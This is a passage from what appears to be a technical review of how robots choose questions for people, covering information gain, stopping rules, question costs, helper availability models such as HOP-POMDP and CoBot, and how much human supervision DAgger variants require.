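which is never more than 1/2 and reaches 1/2 when p = 1/2. Now suppose the robot shows the same motion twice. The noisy choice model gives each option a probability of 1/2 whatever the person's weights, so p = 1/2 and no other question can score higher. Yet the robot learns nothing, because Bayes' rule halves the probability of every candidate and the rescaling doubles them all again.

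Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 version, which scores a pair by its less useful answer, has the same flaw, since the smaller of p and 1 − p also peaks at p = 1/2. Their guarantee doesn't help, because it concerns the volume before rescaling, and ten such pointless questions in a row would remove 99.9% of that volume.

Volume removal had still worked reasonably well in earlier studies, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the search. A program looking for the best pair usually stops at one that only scores higher than similar pairs, and that pair may well be more useful than the one with the perfect score.

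### The robot's uncertainty and the person's

Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest information gain, which they write as a difference:

gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty when answering).

Both terms are in bits, with 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The robot doesn't know the person's weights, so it averages the second term over all the candidate weights.

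Suppose a question is hard because every candidate set of weights makes the two motions equally good. The robot can't predict the answer (1 bit), but neither can the person (1 bit), so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose a question is easy because the person would certainly choose the first motion under half the candidate sets and the second under the other half. The robot is still unsure (1 bit), but the person is not (0 bits), so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers.

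Most questions fall in between. In the plate example, suppose a person's reward drops by 1 for every metre per second that the speed differs from their ideal. All three pairs below split the range evenly, so volume removal scores them equally.

| Speeds offered | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s and 5 m/s | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 4.9 m/s and 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 0.007 bits |
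| 2 m/s and 8 m/s | 0.5 | 0.76 bits |

A question counts as "easy" here only if the person answering, whoever they are, would find one option clearly better. Two long, complicated motions can meet that condition and still be tiring to watch. The formula also ignores the effort of switching from the laptop to the scissors and back.

In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 random sets of reward weights. The robot learned the weights faster with information gain on all four tasks, whether or not the simulated people could answer "about equal". Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The test was favourable because the simulated people made mistakes according to the same noisy choice model that the robot used to select its questions.

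The team then tested the rules on people. Fifteen did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation, and twelve watched a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each sequence had 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, and participants didn't know which rule had produced each question. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the information-gain questions easier to answer in all three settings (p < 0.005). Those questions also included fewer pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, though the team reports a significant difference only for the two simulated tasks.

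Afterwards, people preferred the driving and tossing motions that the robot had learned through information gain. The study did not make this comparison for the Fetch, the physical robot, because computing its best motion would have taken too long. It therefore found that the Fetch's questions were easier, but did not test whether they led to better behaviour. The team had also dropped speed from the Fetch's features, so its questions could not have included the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

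In their longer 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues mention later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't learned something it already has.

Information gain is also less useful for choosing questions when the robot's belief is wrong. If careless demonstrations have left the robot confident of something false, it wastes its early questions undoing the error. Merker and colleagues therefore edit the belief before the first question. They keep what the robot learned about features the person demonstrated consistently, discard what it concluded about neglected ones, and assume that irrelevant ones hardly matter. The robot also tells the person which features to look at. In simulation, the edited belief did up to 30.8% better than the standard version with few questions, and in the user study both the edited belief and the explanations significantly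 improved what the robot learned.

### When to stop

Even an easy question takes up someone's time. Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a cost c(Q), which could reflect how long it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot looks for the question with the highest value of

I(Q) − c(Q),

where I(Q) is the information gain. If even the best question has a negative value, the robot stops asking.

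In this invented session, each answer leaves less to learn. The last two columns show the value of the best remaining question at two different costs.

| Question | Information gain | Value at a cost of 0.15 | Value at a cost of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.08 (stop) |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.03 | |
| 5 | 0.11 | −0.04 (stop) | |

The robot asks four questions at the lower cost and two at the higher one.

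Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that the best time to stop is when no single question is worth its cost. Because answers overlap in what they reveal, a list of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if the robot asked it now. A list therefore can't be worth its total cost if none of its questions is worth asking alone.

This argument holds for a list that the robot fixes in advance. A robot that picks its second question after hearing the first answer can do slightly better. Suppose only two questions are left, each costs 0.3 bits, and people answer without mistakes. The first identifies the one owner in twenty who cares which side the robot approaches from. It yields 0.29 bits, so the rule stops. The second asks which side. It yields only 0.17 bits if the robot asks it straight away, but a full bit if the robot already knows that this owner cares.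 Asking the first question, and the second only when it applies, has an expected value of

0.286 − 0.3 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.02 bits,

so the robot should have carried on. The loss is tiny here, and stopping a little early at least spares the person. But a question's value can rise after a particular answer, and this also undermines a guarantee that the 2019 paper gave for choosing questions greedily by information gain. In their 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues no longer claim that guarantee, though they keep the stopping proof.

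They tested the stopping rule only in simulation. The cost in their main test was a base amount, ε, minus a discount for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, since such pairs may be easier to interpret. The robot stopped close to the best point on all four tasks. But to set ε, the team simulated 100 users, found the value that would end each session once the learned weights had levelled off, and then applied the average to 100 new users. ε therefore reflects when the researchers thought the robot had learned enough, and they didn't measure anyone's time or patience to set it.

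### How many bits is a second worth?

The weak point of subtracting a question's cost from its value is that it requires an exchange rate between information gain, measured in bits, and the person's cost, measured in seconds or annoyance. For example, the exchange rate determines whether the robot should prefer a quick question that takes 5 seconds and yields 0.2 bits or a slow one that takes 20 seconds and yields 0.6 bits.

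| Price of one second | Value of quick question | Value of slow question | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 0.15 | 0.40 | Asks the slow question |
| 0.03 bits | 0.05 | 0.00 | Asks the quick question |
| 0.05 bits | −0.05 | −0.40 | Stops |

Information theory can't determine which row is right. The same problem arises in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, which compares its planner for sequences of tasks with a method based on information gain. That method has to multiply the costs by a scale factor to make them comparable with the gains.

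Dividing value by cost avoids part of the difficulty. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose the type of question that yields the most bits of information per second. They timed online workers on three ways of sorting words into positive and negative. The last column of the table is the time per answer multiplied by the number of answers.

| Type of question | Time per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
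|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

A ranking gives the most information per answer, but picking one word out of four takes the least time. Choosing questions by bits of information per second reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone. The timings came directly from people, but the answers came from simulated annotators that the team built from human ratings. Ranking four videos of a robot would also take much longer than ranking four words.

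A robot also can't tell from a ratio when to stop asking questions. In the earlier example, the quick question yields 0.04 bits per second and the slow one 0.03, so the robot asks the quick one even if neither is worth the interruption. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues have the robot stop when the remaining uncertainty drops below a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

A robot can also waste questions on distinctions that never affect what it does, because different reward weights often lead to the same motion. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) selects pairs of motions by regret, which measures how much worse off the person would be if the robot settled on one motion when they wanted the other. In a simulated navigation task with 19 weights, nearly every run found the person's preferred route within five questions. When information gain was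 used to select pairs, the chosen routes were still about 15% worse for the person than the best ones, on average, after eight questions. Yet the learned weights were equally inaccurate under both rules.

Regret also produced easier questions in a driving task, where the simulated person had a 94% chance of answering correctly, compared with 84% for information gain. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) also found a rule that outperformed information gain. With random questions, the robot needed 958 answers from simulated users to bring its error in predicting their preferences down to 10%. It needed 563 with information gain and 413 with a rule that focuses on unresolved boundaries between preferred and rejected outcomes.

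Measuring a question's value by its effect on the task makes it easier to discuss how much human effort the question is worth. The lost delivery robot in the section on oracles could compare the effort a person spends answering with the value of a correct delivery. An owner may have some idea how many seconds of their time a better route is worth, but probably not how many a bit of information is worth.

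### Comparing different types of feedback

Fitzgerald and colleagues use information gain to choose between types of feedback. Their algorithm, INQUIRE, treats every answer as a choice from a set. A demonstration is a choice from all possible motions, which INQUIRE approximates with a random sample. A correction replaces the motion shown with another from that sample, and a yes-or-no rating accepts or rejects a single motion. The noisy choice model gives the probability of each possible answer, so the robot can find the most informative question of each type and then compare them.

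When all query types had the same cost, INQUIRE began with a demonstration in three of four simulated tasks and then asked mostly preference queries. This fits a proof by Bıyık and colleagues that, under their model of demonstrations, collecting demonstrations before preference queries yields at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. In the fourth task, which didn't allow demonstrations, INQUIRE asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to preference queries.

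Designers can also set a cost for each type of feedback. Fitzgerald and colleagues used 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a yes-or-no rating, which led the robot to ask for more yes-or-no ratings. Averaged over the tasks, their method, INQUIRE, learned more for a given total cost than methods restricted to one type.

INQUIRE divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no rating, but its information gain is divided by a number only 1.9 times as large. The unit of cost can also change which question the robot asks. Suppose a demonstration would yield 1.5 bits and a rating 0.9. If the costs are 20 and 5 minutes, the scores are 0.50 and 0.56, and the robot asks for the rating. If the designer converts the same costs to 1,200 and 300 seconds, the scores become 0.21 and 0.16, and the robot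 asks for the demonstration. Dividing by the cost itself would give the same choice in either unit.

Fitzgerald and colleagues present their four costs only as an example, and even the order of those costs is debatable. Demonstrations usually take longer than ratings, but in a study by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, who also co-wrote INQUIRE, both were among the least mentally demanding types of feedback.

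A simulated oracle answered every question in the INQUIRE experiments as well as it could. The robot also assumed that people are equally reliable with every type of feedback, but a slip during a demonstration may only make the motion slightly worse, while a slip on a yes-or-no rating reverses its meaning. Switching to low-effort ratings might therefore be less beneficial with real people. The number of questions is also fixed in advance, so the costs affect only what the robot asks.

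### Limits on asking

An owner who can't say how much a question costs them may still be able to set a limit, such as three questions a day. If the day's possible questions are worth 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, a limit of three has the same effect as a cost of 0.25 bits per question. The two methods give different results when the value of the possible questions varies from day to day. After a house move, the limit might block a question worth 0.6 bits, while on a quiet day it would allow three trivial ones. With a limit, the robot also has to decide whether to ask a question in the morning without knowing what it will need to ask in the afternoon.

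SPARQ, the method in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combines a budget with two other restraints. A simulated robot arm learns by trial and error to pick up a cube and can query an oracle for the right action. It does so only when its results have worsened or failed to improve for a set number of steps, and it must wait between queries. Each query also reduces the reward by 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful grasp.

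| When the robot asks | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after paying for requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ halved the number of requests compared with always asking, but asking at random worked just as well. The paper attributes this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is useful at almost any moment, and argues that SPARQ spreads its requests more evenly. Even spacing may matter to a person, but in this experiment a program answered the requests. Always asking had the highest return even after the penalty for requests was subtracted, so the penalty was too small to discourage them. SPARQ also used only about an eighth of its budget, so the fall in requests must have come from the progress check and the waiting period.

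The progress check would be hard to transfer to preference learning. The arm can measure its distance from the cube, but a robot learning how someone likes their coffee carried has yet to learn what counts as progress. It could keep getting better at the wrong motion without ever asking a question.

*PACT* gives a household robot a daily budget for questions. Each simulated day has twelve hourly steps. At each step, the robot guesses what the person is trying to do and then what help they need, and it can ask about either before acting. Once the budget is gone, the robot has to act on its best guess.

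This system uses costs as well as a budget. The main version learns from a reward of 1 for correctly acting without asking and 1 − c for asking a necessary question. An unnecessary question earns −c, and failing to ask a necessary one earns −1. Another version asks when its estimated probability of needing to ask exceeds the cost of an interruption divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake is five times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 0.2. This ratio is more natural to set than one in bits per second, because people can say how many interruptions they would put up with to avoid one mistake.

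*PACT* compares methods using a score that penalizes questions by dividing the robot's accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asks one question every two steps, or two hours, it has to be right more than 90% of the time to score higher. All questions count equally, so one about the person's general plan lowers the score as much as one about which cup they want.

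A version that relied on a few worked examples in its instructions asked questions most often and achieved high accuracy, but the two versions described above also did well with fewer questions. They often asked many questions at first and fewer as they gained experience with the household.

The household members were ten simulated people in five simulated homes, and a language model generated their behaviour. In earlier tests, their daily intentions resembled those of real participants. That is some evidence that they plan their days realistically, but it doesn't show how a real person would react to the robot's questions.

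## Planning for people who may not answer

Even a cheap, informative question is worth little if nobody answers it. In their 2011 paper on people who help mobile robots, Rosenthal and colleagues made that possibility part of the robot's plans. They call their model a HOP-POMDP, where HOP stands for "human observation provider", because the people in it can tell the robot where it is but not which way to go. Each person has four properties:

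- a location, such as an office, which is the only place where the robot can ask them
- an availability, α, the probability that they give any answer at all
- an accuracy, η, the probability that an answer is right if they give one
- a cost of being asked, λ, which can differ between people and which the robot knows in advance

Silence is a possible observation with probability 1 − α, so the robot can plan for it. Repeating the question doesn't help in this model because a person who is away will still be away a moment later, whereas repeated readings of a noisy sensor can average out its errors. After a silence, the robot therefore takes the best action that doesn't involve asking.

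### Heading for the person who rarely answers

The paper tests the model on a benchmark with five states. The robot starts in state 1 and heads for one of two offices, states 2 and 3. It reaches the intended office 75% of the time and the other one 25% of the time, without knowing which it has reached. It then chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 10 and the other to a loss of 10, and the right choice depends on the office. The person in each office can say which office it is. An answer carries a penalty of 1, and silence carries none.

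The odds and stakes are the same as for the lost delivery robot in the section on oracles, so never asking is worth 5, and asking someone who is certain to answer is worth 9. Suppose both people are always right, but the person in office 2 answers 70% of requests and the person in office 3 answers only 40%.

| What happens | Robot heads for office 2 | Robot heads for office 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended office, answer | 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.300 |
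| Other office, answer | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.100 | 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 |
| Intended office, silence | 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.450 |
| Other office, silence | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.150 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 |
| Expected reward | 6.375 | 8.025 |

Any answer leads to a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. After a silence, the robot's best guess is that it has reached the office it was heading for. This guess earns 10 if right and loses 10 if wrong. For office 3, the expected reward is therefore 9 × 0.475 + 10 × 0.450 − 10 × 0.075 = 8.025.

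So the robot does better by heading for the person who is less likely to answer, because silence is evidence of where the robot is. If it heads for office 3 and hears nothing, it is probably outside office 3, where people seldom answer. Its guess is then right 86% of the time (0.450 / 0.525), compared with 60% if it heads for office 2 and hears nothing. The robot needs an answer most when it has gone to the wrong office, so it helps to have the more reliable person there.

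Silence can even reverse the robot's guess about where it is. If the availabilities were 0.9 for office 2 and 0.1 for office 3, a robot that headed for office 2 and heard nothing would have a 75% chance of being outside office 3. It should then act as if it had missed office 2. Doing so is worth 7.8 on average, compared with 4.8 for sticking to its original guess.

Wrong answers reduce all these values. With the original availabilities and answers that are 90% accurate, heading for office 3 is worth 7.075 and heading for office 2 is worth 5.125, which is barely more than never asking.

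### The price of being ignored

Rosenthal and colleagues apply no penalty when a person doesn't answer, because they assume that the request didn't bother that person. They point out that the robot can therefore take a chance on people who seldom reply. In an extreme case, the person in office 2 always answers and the person in office 3 never does. Heading for office 3 is then worth 9.75, more than the 9 that the robot would get if everyone always answered, because the robot can infer from silence that it is at office 3 and receives no penalty for asking.

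That is fine if office 3 is empty, but someone on the phone has to notice the robot, work out what it wants and decide to ignore it, which is most of the interruption. Suppose each ignored request costs 0.5, half as much as an answered one. The value of heading for office 2 falls from 6.375 to 6.19, and the value of heading for office 3 falls from 8.025 to 7.76. The value for office 3 falls further because more of that plan's requests go unanswered, but the robot's choice stays the same. It would stop asking only if an ignored request cost more than about 5.8.

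The charge matters so little here because the stakes are high. If success earned 2 and failure lost 2, never asking would be worth 1 and asking at office 3 would be worth 1.225. A charge of 0.43 per ignored request would cancel that advantage. A household robot's questions about preferences are probably closer to this low-stakes case, since the worst outcome is that the robot carries a coffee cup a little too close to the laptop.

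### Learning who answers

A robot that has just arrived in a building doesn't know anyone's availability or accuracy. It could learn them by asking everyone repeatedly, but Rosenthal and colleagues wanted it to learn while it worked, so their algorithm mixes exploratory actions with the current best plan. After each request, it adjusts its estimate of each person's availability in proportion to b, its belief that it is at that person's office. If t is the number of the current run, silence changes the estimate to

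new estimate = (1 − b/t) × old estimate,

and an answer adds b/t to the same expression. The algorithm updates accuracy in a similar way.

This rule can lower the wrong person's estimate. Suppose that on its tenth run, the robot estimates availability at 0.5 for both office 2 and office 3, and is 75% sure that it is outside office 2. If nobody answers, the estimate for office 2 falls to 0.4625 and the one for office 3 to 0.4875. If the robot was really outside office 3, three-quarters of the total reduction has gone to the person in office 2, who never received the request. Rosenthal and colleagues note that someone who always answers can therefore get too low an estimate if a neighbour never does. The bias was small in their test, where the robot estimated availabilities of 67% and 41% when the true values were 70% and 40%.

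Computing a new plan is slow, so the robot does it only when the evidence clearly contradicts the old one. It compares the answers and silences so far with the numbers its plan assumed, using a chi-squared test, and replans if the result exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for 95% confidence. If the plan assumed an availability of 0.7, for example, 20 requests should bring 14 answers and 6 silences. With only 10 answers, the statistic is

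(10 − 14)²/14 + (10 − 6)²/6 = 3.81,

so the robot keeps its plan. With 9 answers it is 5.95, and the robot replans. In the benchmark, the robot replanned 20 to 30 times when it was learning only availability and 30 to 40 times when it was learning accuracy too. Earlier methods for problems of similar size needed between a thousand and a million new plans, as well as an oracle.

The rewards are harder to interpret. Over 10,000 runs, the learning robot averaged 3.02, while a robot that knew the true values from the start averaged 5.58. Even the higher figure is well below 8.025, and Rosenthal and colleagues associate the route towards the less available person with low rewards. They don't state which availabilities they used for these averages, or whether they discounted later rewards, so the source of the discrepancy is unclear. In any case, exploring greatly reduced the learning robot's reward,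 since a robot that never asked anyone could expect to earn 5.

### CoBot looks for help

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran CoBot, a wheeled robot without arms, in their own building. The availabilities used in the HOP-POMDP came from a study of 78 offices there. On a map of 37 offices in one part of the building, the planner chose a longer route past people who were more often available. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that this would lead to more successful trips, but they report only the planned route.

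In an earlier study, CoBot's helper walked beside it, so help was always available. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010), CoBot escorted a visitor through 12 meetings and asked for its location when it was unsure. It used two signs of uncertainty, which were that its position estimate was too spread out or that its likely positions called for different moves. Without any questions, CoBot took 1,692 seconds. When either sign could trigger a question, it asked 62 questions and took longer, at 2,015 seconds. When both signs were required, it asked 8 questions and took 1,653 seconds.

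Five real visitors then tried a shorter schedule, and CoBot asked each of them nearly the same number of questions. One found the number about right, three found it somewhat too high, and one found it far too high and wouldn't use the robot again unless it asked fewer. The same request evidently burdens some people more than others, even in a group of five.

CoBot also needed people to press elevator buttons. It could wait at the elevator until somebody came, or it could fetch someone from an office, which is faster but interrupts their work. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, asked 50 people how they would feel about such requests. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres, and 17.4% would come from anywhere in the building. Their predicted willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last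 asked and how often it had asked that week. It also depended on whether their help had been needed, since 69% would help again within eight hours if they had found nobody else at the elevator, but only 47% would if somebody else had turned up in the meantime.

The resulting planner separates two things that the HOP-POMDP combines in α: the probability p that a person is in their office, and the probability w that they agree to help. Leaving out the terms for unnecessary and unskilled helpers, the expected cost of trying an office is

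T + p(A + wR) + (1 − pw)F,

where T is the cost of travelling there, A the cost of asking, R the cost of the walk back together and F the cost of failing to get help. The robot pays A whenever someone is in, even if they refuse, so a refusal is no longer free.

A robot might count asking as equivalent to 10 seconds and failing as 300. One office is 20 seconds away, and its occupant is in 90% of the time but agrees to only 30% of requests. Another is 60 seconds away, and its occupant is in 60% of the time and agrees to 90% of requests. The expected total is 253 seconds for the nearer office and 236 for the farther one, so the robot should make the longer trip.

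CoBot always tries the elevator first. It waits there for about as long as it expects fetching someone to take, so in the worst case it takes about twice as long as if it had left at once. In simulation, compared with going straight to the offices, this strategy halved the number of offices CoBot visited on a floor where someone used the elevator every five minutes, and cut it by 20% where someone came every ten minutes.

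In the real building, CoBot first completed 66 trips between floors just by waiting at the elevator for help, which came after one minute on average. This was much sooner than expected from normal elevator traffic, because people were curious about the robot and often followed it. By the time Rosenthal and Veloso tried the new strategy, the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited 190 seconds on average before it set off for the offices. Estimates of people's availability based on the early trips would have been too high by then.

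### Busy people and unhelpful people

A person may ignore a robot because they never help robots or because they have two minutes to get to a meeting. A single availability value can't distinguish these cases. For *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) had 140 online workers play a game in which they repaired computers in a virtual office. A lost mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The workers ignored 45.3% of the 1,260 requests, declined 21.3% and helped correctly with 29.3%.

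From these data, the team fitted a formula for the probability that a person helps:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^−f), with f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

Here h is the person's own helpfulness (0 for an average person), b is how busy they are, and ρ is the share of their last five encounters in which the robot asked for something. The table applies the formula to an average person and to someone one standard deviation more helpful. "Fairly busy" means the person has barely enough time to help and still finish their own task.

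| Situation | Average person | More helpful person |
|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 92% |
| Fairly busy, asked in 1 of 5 encounters | 24% | 78% |
| Fairly busy, asked in 5 of 5 encounters | 11% | 58% |

Frequent requests put off only busy people. In their free time, participants helped about as often however much the robot had asked before.

Nanavati and colleagues then compared a robot that used the full formula with one that tracked only each person's helpfulness, which they describe as similar to a HOP-POMDP. Both robots lost 0.2 for every request, answered or not, and earned 1 for reaching the right room. The robot with the full formula made 7.8 requests per session instead of 10.4, and people turned down or ignored 3.9 of them instead of 6.9, so it received slightly more help despite asking less. The helpers were paid players with only game points at stake, so the percentages may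 not hold in an office, although the effect of being busy probably does.

A real robot would have to notice when someone is busy. The robot in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) predicted when it could interrupt people, and it did its own task better as a result. People kept up their performance even when it interrupted them.

Looking for helpful people also creates a fairness problem, because they end up doing most of the helping. Nanavati and colleagues cite research that women tend to be more altruistic than men, or that others expect them to be, so a robot that learns whom to ask could burden women more. They suggest penalising repeated requests to the same person.

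Robots can also stop asking people for help too soon. In one example from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot's estimate of the probability that a person would help fell to 5% after two refusals. Then the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The person had apparently refused more because the robot hadn't given a reason than because they were unwilling to help. If the robot had stopped asking at 5%, it would not have learned that the person would help once given a reason.

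### Choosing a format that people will answer

How likely a person is to answer also depends on what the robot asks for. Someone may be happy to tap "yes" or "no" but unwilling to get up and guide the robot's arm. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) introduced adaptive feedback selection, which accounts for this. A 2026 journal version with the same title added tests with people.

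The method teaches a robot to avoid side effects, such as knocking over a vase while delivering a toy. The robot groups similar situations and asks mostly about groups where its predictions have been wrong. It then chooses a format for the questions, such as approval of a single action, a choice between two actions, a correction or a demonstration. Each format f has a probability ψ of getting a response and a cost C in time or mental effort. The robot picks the format with the highest value of

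ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / (n + ε)),

where t counts the rounds of questions, n is the number of times the robot has received feedback in that format, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The papers call V the information gain, but the name is confusing. V measures the mismatch that remains between people's labels and the robot's predictions after it has trained on them. A small V means that the robot has learned well from the format, which is why V is below the line. The square root favours formats that the robot has rarely received.

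In an invented example in round 20, the robot has received 12 approvals and 4 corrections.

| Format | ψ | C | V | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Correction | 0.6 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 2.87 |

The robot asks for a correction rather than approval, although a correction takes three times as much effort and the person is less likely to give it. If the probability of getting a correction were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the score for requesting one would drop to 2.53 and the robot would ask for approval.

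The robot deducts the full cost of a format from its budget whether or not the person responds, but n goes up only when feedback arrives. Because ε is tiny, a format that has never had a response keeps an enormous second term, so the robot keeps requesting it until someone responds. If people respond to a format one time in ten, the robot has to ask about ten times before it tries anything else. Counting requests instead of responses in n would fix this.

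In simulation, the method did as well as or better than choosing the format that took the least effort or the one people were most likely to provide. The user study had 30 participants and used a Kinova arm that carried a plush toy and a box past fragile objects. After practising with four formats, each person rated how likely they were to respond in each one and how much effort it took. They then trained the arm under four strategies.

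| Strategy | Penalty for side effects | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Same method, situations picked at random | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Same method, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Earlier method based on how reliable the person is | 5.00 | 2.64 |

Choosing the situations and the format clearly helped, since fixing the format or picking situations at random almost tripled the penalty. The advantage over the earlier method is less certain, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of the adaptive method's average. The paper's conclusion that adaptive selection reduces workload is stronger than its results support, because the only significant difference in workload was between the earlier method and the version with random situations.

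The study also couldn't test the part of the method that deals with silence, because the participants, as in other laboratory studies, had come to answer questions. The response probabilities were the participants' own predictions after a little practice, and the paper doesn't compare them with how often people responded.

### Late answers and fading patience

Adaptive feedback selection assumes that people respond immediately or not at all, and that the probability of a response never changes. The HOP-POMDP likewise treats a request that times out as unanswered, even if an answer arrives a minute later. This is reasonable when the robot asks which corridor it is in, because it will have moved on before a late answer arrives. But if it asks how close coffee may come to a laptop, the answer is just as useful hours later, so the robot could send the question to the owner's phone and continue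 working.

While waiting for an answer, the robot would have to decide what to do and what else to ask. Near-copies of the open question would be wasteful, as they are when questions are chosen in batches. Nanavati and colleagues leave delayed remote help to future work. When a person takes over late, the robot also has to work out which earlier action they objected to.

Even a prompt answer may not help much. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot that gets stuck can alert an operator, who may or may not step in. The robot has to account for the operator's expertise and the chance that help won't improve the situation.

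The fixed probabilities are a more serious problem for a robot that stays in one home for years. Rosenthal and Veloso's planner lowers its estimate of willingness after frequent requests, but it chooses each office by the cost of the current request, without accounting for its effect on later ones. Nanavati and colleagues' planner looks ahead, but it counts only the last five encounters, so its model treats a person's patience as fully restored after five encounters without a request.

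Suppose instead that a person answers the first request with probability 0.7 and that every request, answered or not, permanently reduces this probability by a tenth. The expected number of answers is then

0.7 + 0.63 + 0.567 + … = 0.7 / 0.1 = 7,

however long the robot keeps asking. A model with a fixed availability of 0.7 would predict 70 answers from 100 requests. Each early request also uses up part of a small supply. After the first one, the robot can expect only 6.3 more answers from this person, even if they ignored the question.

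## Learning from interventions and the cost of keeping watch

In learning from interventions, the robot learns from what a supervisor does after taking over. The robot never asks for anything, so it can't wear out the supervisor's patience with requests. But it needs the supervisor to watch it all the time, which is more demanding than answering questions.

Suppose a supervisor watches a robot arm for an hour and takes over ten times, for 30 seconds each. Most papers would report that the person controlled about 8% of the steps. But the robot could make its next mistake at any second, so the supervisor can't cook, write or look after anything else during the other 55 minutes. At $20 an hour, the takeovers account for only $1.67 of the $20 spent on supervision. If the robot improves until it needs only one minute of takeovers, the reported effort falls by 80%, but the supervisor still has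 to watch for the full hour.

### When the person decides

In the original DAgger, the learner often stays in control while the expert supplies the right actions. A driver whose steering has only intermittent effect, or none, can't feel how the car responds and starts to steer badly. To avoid this, *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the expert decide when to take over ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The expert takes the wheel on seeing danger, keeps full control until the car is safe, and presses a button to hand control back. Only the expert's actions during takeovers become new training data.

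The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger from the same number of expert actions. Each training round was supposed to add 2,000 of these, but the last HG-DAgger round added fewer because the expert rarely had to intervene by then. As the car's driving improves, someone has to watch longer to collect each expert action, and a count of actions leaves out that time.

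The test on a real car took two people, a safety driver who monitored the car at all times and the expert, who used a second steering wheel and pedals. Kelly and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly spot and react to danger.

### When the robot calls

Alternatively, the robot can decide when it needs someone. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot calls a supervisor when it reaches a novel or risky state. It treats a state as novel when several copies of its controller disagree about what to do, and as risky when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. If it checked only for novelty, it would not call for help with the hard part of threading a ring over a peg, which it has seen many times and still gets wrong.

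The user sets a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may call. With a budget of 1%, it calls when a state is more novel, or riskier, than 99% of the states it has visited. In the ring task, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each figure is close to 1%, but together they amount to nearly twice as many calls as a person who agreed to 1% would expect. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are around. The budget limits how often the robot calls, but the method still relies on somebody responding to every call.

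They define the supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers per attempt, I is the average number of steps the person controls in each, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, also in steps. The formula has no term for watching. That suits a robot that calls, but it makes HG-DAgger look cheaper than it is. While training one simulated robot on the ring task, HG-DAgger needed 1.49 takeovers and 20.3 human-controlled steps per successful attempt, compared with 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 steps for ThriftyDAgger. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if a switch costs more than 38 steps.

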